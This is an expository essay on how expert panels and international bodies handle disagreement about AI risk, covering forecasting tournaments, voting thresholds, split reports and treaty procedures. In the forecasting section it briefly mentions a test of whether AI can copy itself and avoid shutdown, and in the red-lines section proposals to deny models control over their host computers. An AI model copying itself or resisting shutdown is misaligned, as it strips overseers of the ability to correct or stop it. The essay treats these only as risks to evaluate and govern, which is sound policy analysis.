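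Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. Most found the work harder than an ordinary project but thought the results were better, and serious conflicts were rare. Few gave up their original theory. One remarked that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider." The sample probably makes the method look better than it is, because nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied.

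### Two attempts to settle the argument about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a non-profit that studies prediction, has applied these ideas to AI. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 experts and 89 *superforecasters* estimated risks to humanity and tried to persuade one another. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events, mostly in politics and economics over a few months or years. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* reports the median estimates for this century. AI experts put the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe at 12% and human extinction at 3%, while superforecasters put them at 2.1% and 0.38%. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, participants agreed considerably more about AI's near future than about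 its risks.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) then tried a smaller, more intensive format. Its report *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes how 11 "concerned" experts and 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, worked together for eight weeks in April and May 2023. They read background material, debated online and on video calls, and looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

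| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that beats humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Some very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Many participants did not attribute even the small changes they made to the arguments. FRI found moderate evidence that misunderstanding did not cause the disagreement, since each side could summarise the other's case well. Both camps expected very capable AI, but they disagreed about how quickly it would far surpass people in every field, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

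More basic differences lay behind these. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what had happened to species that met a more intelligent one. The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted to see AI systems demonstrate dangerous abilities.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. FRI expected this kind of question to close only about 5% of the gap. An invented pair of participants shows why the figure is so low:

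| | Chance of such a finding | Risk estimate if it happens | Risk estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned participant (now at 20%) | 50% | 26% | 14% |
| Sceptic (now at 0.12%) | 10% | 0.75% | 0.05% |

A positive finding would worry both of them and widen the gap from 20 percentage points to 25, while a negative one would narrow it to 14. Each person's current estimate must equal the average of their two possible later estimates, weighted by how likely they think each is. A crux can therefore be expected to narrow the gap only if the two sides also disagree about how likely each finding is. An observer who put the chance of a positive finding at 30% would expect a gap of about 17 points.

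The camps still disagreed after the exercise, but a panel could learn a lot from it. It replaced a vague dispute about whether AI is dangerous with specific disagreements about speed, goals and society's response, and it identified evidence that both sides would take seriously.

### A standing panel of forecasters

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) started a monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which is due to run until 2028. FRI's *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Panelists explain their forecasts in writing, and many of the questions have dates by which anyone can check the answers. The experts disagree widely. When asked what share of US sales of newly approved drugs in 2040 would come from drugs that AI discovered, the top quarter of experts forecast 50% and the bottom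 quarter 10%.

Profession explains little of that disagreement. FRI made 408 pairwise comparisons among computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and found statistically significant differences in 32, not many more than chance would produce. So choosing panellists from a mix of professions may not produce a balance of opinions.

In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put it at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). Separate forecasts for slow and rapid progress help distinguish disagreement about how fast AI will improve from disagreement about how dangerous fast improvement would be. Experts and superforecasters were closer on smaller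 disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

### Forecasts in the Safety Report

In the 2026 Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues used FRI's work to make the outlook for AI more specific. They cite a median forecast that AI will use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030. They also cite a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI research would soon speed up so much that six years of progress would take two. AI forecasting experts put the chance at 20% and superforecasters at 8%, and the report gives both figures without averaging them.

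The chapter on loss of control has no figures like those given for electricity, even though this is the risk on which experts differ most. It states only that expert opinion "varies greatly", which could describe a split between 5% and 15% or one between 0.1% and 20%. Caution about the results of the 2023 collaboration was reasonable, since they were old by then and came from only 22 people, but the chapter could have included them with that warning.

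### Objections to the numbers

Nobody can check whether experts are well calibrated on events that have never happened, and even a long record of forecasts about rare events is weak evidence of calibration. If 100 independent disasters each have a 1% chance of happening, there is a 37% chance that none will. A forecaster who had put each at 0.1% would then look right despite underestimating the risks tenfold.

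Near-term questions offer some check, and the 2022 participants did poorly on them. The Forecasting Research Institute published a follow-up, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, in September 2025. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, both groups badly underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters gave only a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that occurred. This is a reason to trust superforecasters less on AI than on elections. But it doesn't show that the worried experts are right about extinction, because someone can misjudge how fast AI improves and still be right about how dangerous it is.

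The results also depend on whom the organisers ask. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the 2023 collaboration, and members of the effective altruism community suggested the concerned participants. Some of the Delphi experts nominated themselves, and 79% came from Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers, and that experts may be most worried about their own specialty. It helps if organisers publish how they chose participants and also ask a second group chosen in a different way.

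Precise figures can mislead, too. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) first reported that experts saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. Readers pointed out that the question had asked what share of the panel would choose the rapid scenario in 2030 as the closest to reality. An expert who answered 23% could have been almost certain of that share without giving rapid progress a 23% chance. FRI corrected the wording. The precision also made the mistake possible to find, because a vague phrase such as "some experts expect rapid progress" would have hidden it.

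None of these procedures produces a decision. If a government had decided to act whenever the chance of danger was above 1%, the concerned group's estimate of 20% would require action and the sceptics' 0.12% would not. The government would still have to choose which group to believe, or act on an average that neither accepts. It could fund tests for self-copying, since both groups said the results would matter to them, but somebody would have to decide whether developers may release new models before the results arrive.

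## Voting, majority reports and agreements without everyone

Suppose 40 experts consider five possible risks from frontier AI. 39 of them think the first risk belongs in their report, 34 the second, 24 the third, 12 the fourth and 5 the fifth. The risks they publish depend on how many experts must agree to include each one.

| Rule | Supporters needed | Risks included |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 40 | None |
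| 90% | 36 | The one with 39 supporters |
| Two-thirds | 27 | Those with 39 and 34 |
| Simple majority | 21 | Those with 39, 34 and 24 |
| 10% | 4 | All five |

Under unanimity, one doubter can keep out a risk that 39 colleagues accept. A simple majority rule takes this veto away from every member, including one whose employer would have to pay for the remedy. It doesn't get the last two risks accepted, because most members don't believe in them. Voting therefore helps much more with risks that are expensive to remedy than with risks that only a minority takes seriously.

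A 10% threshold would let in all five, but the panel would then assert something on behalf of 40 people that 35 of them do not support. It can avoid this by setting a high threshold for endorsing a risk and a low one for reporting it. For example, it could endorse risks with at least 27 supporters, report those with at least four, and print the count each time. A minister who doesn't know which members to trust might treat five supporters out of 40 as roughly a 12.5% chance that the risk is real, which is a lot if the harm would be catastrophic.

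A threshold of four would catch most minority views that are reasonably common among experts. If 15% of a field believes in a risk and the organisers choose 40 members at random, there is an 87% chance that at least four members will share the belief, and practically no chance that 21 will. If only 5% of the field believes in it, the chance of finding four falls to 14%. But a company with four friendly members could get almost any claim printed, so supporters of a reported risk should still have to give their evidence.

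### Votes by scientists

Guston (2005), in *Institutional Design for Socially Robust Knowledge*, argues that votes among scientists give decision-makers information that a single agreed statement hides. Votes show how divided the experts are and, if they are public, who held which view. Many people dislike the idea of scientists voting on facts, and Guston accepts that a vote cannot change them.

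Guston's main example is the artificial sweetener saccharin. The US National Toxicology Program publishes a list of substances that cause cancer in humans or can reasonably be expected to, and saccharin had been on it since 1981. In 1997 an industry group, the Calorie Control Council, asked the program to remove it. A draft review concluded that saccharin caused tumours in rats in a way unlikely to happen in people. Two groups of government scientists voted 7–3 and 6–2 to remove it, an outside panel meeting in public voted 4–3 to keep it, and the program's executive committee voted 6–3 to remove it. The program left saccharin off the list it published in May 2000.

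Members of the outside panel told Guston that the mixed votes "sent a message" about the uncertainty in the data. Guston also used the panel's published votes on many substances to check whether its membership was balanced. Members from industry were less protective than the majority in 7 of 41 votes, compared with 4 of 89 for academics. The only trade union member was never less protective than the majority, and was more protective in 3 of 21 votes. These numbers are small, but Guston could not have got them from a consensus statement.

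A vote count doesn't show why people voted as they did. One member of the outside panel described a personal bias of "when in doubt, regulate", which is an attitude to risk rather than a reading of the evidence. According to a newspaper report that Guston quotes, at least one member who voted to keep saccharin on the list probably would not have voted to add it. The panel's 4–3 result may therefore have depended on saccharin already being on the list. Separate votes on how strong the evidence is and on what to do about it would make such results easier to interpret.

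Votes can also show that experts are nearly unanimous, and a vote count is more informative than the words "broad consensus". EDF, an American environmental group, counted 52 votes by scientific panels on a set of listings that the same program had recommended, and 51 were in favor.

### How the cancer agency handles a split

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, combines consensus with voting. It brings together a working group of scientists for about eight days to judge whether something can cause cancer. Its rules define consensus as broad agreement but "not necessarily unanimity", and let the chair poll members when agreement isn't apparent (IARC, 2019). If members interpret the science very differently, the group may print the alternative views, the reasons for them and how much support each had.

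The agency also lets experts with a conflict of interest contribute without voting. They can attend as "invited specialists", who join the discussion but cannot draft the text on cancer data or take part in the evaluation. The same arrangement would let an AI company's staff explain their test results to a panel without helping to decide what the results mean.

In 2011, an IARC working group split over whether radiation from mobile phones causes brain tumours. *Non-Ionizing Radiation, Part 2* (2013) records that a majority found "limited" evidence in humans, meaning that a causal link was credible but that chance or bias could also explain the data. A minority thought the evidence was too inconsistent to support any conclusion, noting, for instance, that rates of one type of tumour had not risen along with phone use. IARC classified the radiation as "possibly carcinogenic". If the group had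 needed unanimity, it would probably have had to choose a weaker category, because the evidence from animals was limited too.

The published volume includes both views but does not state how many members held each. Microwave News, which covers research on this kind of radiation, reported that six members were holding out near the end of the meeting and that only one dissenter remained in the room for the final vote. Another member who disagreed had already left. The other five may have been persuaded, or just tired after eight days. The dissenters had talked of filing a minority opinion, but according to Microwave News' *IARC Publishes Rationale for RF*, no signed statement appeared, and their view went into the last paragraph of the evaluation.

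Opponents can use a split vote against a finding. In 2015 a majority of another IARC group concluded that there was sufficient evidence that processed meat causes cancer in humans. According to The National Provisioner's *Meat industry speaks out about WHO claim that processed meat causes cancer*, the American beef industry's association stressed that the 22 experts had failed to reach consensus and "had to settle for 'majority' agreement". That remark would carry much more weight after a vote of 12 to 10 than after one of 20 to 2, so a group that discloses a split has good reason to publish the count.

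### A commission that split

Commissions that advise governments can publish a majority report and let dissenting members write their own. In 1999 a British royal commission on long-term care recommended that the state pay for older people's personal care, such as help with washing and dressing, whatever their income. Two members, Joel Joffe and David Lipsey, dissented, arguing that the plan would be expensive and would mostly benefit people who could already afford care.

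The British government largely agreed with the dissenters and made only nursing care free in England. The Scottish Parliament followed the majority, and Scotland introduced free personal care for people aged 65 and over in 2002.

If the commission had insisted on unanimity, its members might have settled on a vague call for fairer funding. Instead they split and produced two detailed proposals, each of which a government used. The split also made it easier for ministers in London to reject the majority's proposal, though they might well have rejected a unanimous report because of its cost. A split report on AI would suit rules that one country can adopt alone, such as testing before a model goes on sale there. It would help less with a danger that crosses borders, because a country that followed the majority could still be harmed by a model built in a country that followed the dissent.

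### Letting states amend a scientific report

A supermajority rule requires more than half the votes but less than all of them. In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) propose using one to divide power between scientists and governments. A committee of 15 to 20 experts would write the panel's annual report, and a council of 40 member states would review it. Any state could add a footnote of dissent, but the council would need a two-thirds majority to change the experts' wording.

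The experts' text therefore stands unless enough states vote to change it. If all 40 states voted, an amendment would need 27 votes, so a government that wanted to delete a warning about loss of control would have to persuade 26 others. But in the IPCC's line-by-line approval, one government can hold up a sentence. Morse and colleagues chose voting partly because a report on AI has to come out every year, and the IPCC's cycle is much longer.

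The same arithmetic puts the whole report at risk, because 14 states could deny it the two-thirds majority it would need for approval.

The proposal also separates what the experts endorse from what they report. They would agree on the annual report by consensus, but with a norm of including "all credible positions". This is a sensible way to protect minority views, although somebody still has to decide which positions are credible. Companies and civil society groups would have separate advisory councils, each of which could add a footnote only if its members were unanimous. A single charity with an unusual concern, or a single company with an awkward test result, therefore couldn't add a footnote without the agreement of the rest of its council.

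The General Assembly's design protects the text more completely because it gives no UN body a say over the report, but it also leaves governments with less of a stake in the result.

### Adopted unless everyone objects

For some decisions, the World Trade Organization (WTO) requires consensus to reject a proposal rather than to adopt it. Under the trade agreement that preceded the WTO, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling. *Arrested Norm Development* recounts that even the European Economic Community, the EU's forerunner, conceded in 1988 that this might seem "illogical".

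The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* introduced *reverse consensus*, under which members adopt a ruling unless they decide by consensus not to. The winner can therefore save a ruling by objecting to its rejection.

It also applies when a country asks for a panel to hear a dispute. On 24 November 2026 the United States objected to Brazil's first request for a panel on American import duties. If Brazil asks again at the next meeting, the members must set up the panel then unless all of them, including Brazil, agree not to. The American objection can therefore cause only a short delay.

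But the WTO kept ordinary consensus for appointing the seven members of its Appellate Body, which hears appeals. Each case needs three members, but the United States has blocked new appointments for years and all seven seats are now empty. WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that a proposal to fill the seats, backed by 132 members, failed for the 102nd time at the same November meeting. The United States argues that the body went beyond the WTO agreements by creating new obligations, and says it has identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019.

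This gave losing countries their veto back. When a country appeals, members cannot adopt the ruling until the appeal is over, and no appeal can finish while the Appellate Body has no judges. In February 2026 the United States itself appealed to the body against a ruling on some of its tax credits, as Kanth (2026) reported in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*. Some members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the agreement covers only the countries that have joined.

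Reverse consensus could be valuable for a severe AI risk. For instance, governments might agree that when an international inspector finds a model dangerous, the finding takes effect unless all of them reject it. The WTO's experience shows that they would need to protect the inspector's appointment and budget from a veto. One simple safeguard would be to let governments choose inspectors by vote and to keep each inspector in office until they choose a successor.

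### Tightening a treaty by vote

Governments can also negotiate a treaty by consensus and allow votes on later changes, as they did with the *Montreal Protocol*, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They can tighten its limits on the basis of regular scientific assessments. They must circulate a proposal at least six months before the meeting and make "every effort" to reach consensus, but as a last resort they can decide by a two-thirds majority.

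At first, that majority also had to include countries responsible for at least half of the total consumption of the chemicals. A 1990 amendment, published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, replaced this requirement. The two-thirds must now include a majority of the developing countries that have special terms under the treaty and a majority of all the others, so neither group can impose stricter limits on the other.

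The new limits apply even to countries that voted against them. *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* quotes the rule that such decisions bind all parties and normally take effect six months after formal notice. The *Montreal Protocol Handbook* confirms that this applied to the tighter limits agreed in Copenhagen in 1992. Some adjustments are very small. In *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, governments lowered one figure in the formula for a group of substitute chemicals from 3.1% to 2.8%. Countries would probably not have gone through a new round of ratification for that. The prospect of a vote can also encourage compromise, as it may have done in the final talks on the AI Act.

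The procedure covers only chemicals already on the treaty's lists. Adding a new one requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

An AI treaty could copy the distinction by fixing in advance which dangerous abilities developers must test for, and letting governments vote each year on the tests and the limits. That would help keep the tests up to date. The double majority would be harder to copy. If countries with frontier AI developers formed one group and all others formed another, the first group might consist of little more than the United States and China. With only those two members, each would have a veto, because a majority would require both.

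### Agreements among the willing

People who already agree can also publish a statement without the others. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Bengio, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

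The sentence committed nobody to anything. The three companies kept building more powerful models, and they could say they were prioritizing the risk by building them carefully.

Two statements in 2025 asked for more. In September, a call for "red lines" urged governments to agree internationally by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do. Hinton and Bengio also signed the open letter on superintelligence in October, but the heads of the three companies did not. The letter makes broad scientific consensus a condition for lifting a ban on developing superintelligence, so scientists who doubt it can be done safely would keep the ban in place by withholding their agreement. That reverses the usual effect of requiring consensus, at least on paper. The letter has no legal force, and development continues as before. Governments do not appear to have reached the agreement on red lines either.

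Organisers can also publish ideas that only some participants support. In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries met in London for the Athens Roundtable to discuss unacceptable AI risks. They included people from governments, AI companies, universities and charities. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* lists ideas from the meeting that "gathered notable support" and states that they do not represent full consensus.

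This low threshold let some demanding proposals through. Participants discussed banning AI systems that update themselves while running, denying advanced models control over the computers that host them, and keeping systems with "superhuman persuasion" abilities off the market. The summary prints objections alongside the proposals. For example, some participants noted that AI was already helping to improve AI, so any limit on self-improvement would look arbitrary. By contrast, the EU's expert group had dropped even the term "red lines".

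The comparison makes the Athens format look better than it should, because nobody expected its list to guide companies or shape a law. The Future Society also had a stake in the subject, since it had helped launch the September call. It does not say how many participants counted as "notable support", so readers can't tell whether 50 people backed an idea or only ten. A show of hands on each proposal would have fixed this in a few minutes. Many participants warned that red lines could become purely symbolic unless outsiders had technical means to check whether a company had crossed them.

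### When the losers leave

People who lose a vote may refuse to take part. Some participants in London expected AI companies to respond to strict rules by threatening to withdraw their services or by avoiding regions that adopted such rules. States can also refuse to take part. Supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty got it adopted over three objections by moving it to a vote, but Russia never signed it and the United States never ratified it, so two of the world's largest arms exporters are outside it. The 163 votes in October 2026 for negotiations on autonomous weapons did not make either country negotiate.

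A strict rule with fewer members can still do more good than a weak one that covers everyone. In the earlier example of five AI developers, unanimity would give one week of safety testing and majority voting would give six, but D and E would be worse off under the longer rule and might leave. Suppose that all five are equally risky and that each week of testing removes a tenth of a developer's original risk. One week of testing by all five would remove 10% of the total risk, while six weeks by the remaining three would remove 36%. Majority voting would do worse only if D and E were each more than seven and a half times as risky as the others. A developer may resist testing because it expects its models to fail, so D and E could be that much riskier.

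Countries that stay may also comply half-heartedly. A government that voted against a rule can enforce it slowly or write exceptions into its own law, and other countries may struggle to prove this. The problem matters less for a finding, which nobody has to carry out.

A majority can also be wrong because its members rely on the same evidence. If 21 experts each have a 70% chance of judging a model correctly, and their errors are independent, a majority of them will be right about 97% of the time. If they all rely on the same test, which is right 70% of the time, the majority will also be right only 70% of the time, even if the vote is 21 to 0. If one member had run a different test and found a danger that the shared test missed, that member would lose by 20 to 1 and fall short of a 10% reporting threshold. The finding would then reach readers only if a single member could publish a dissent.
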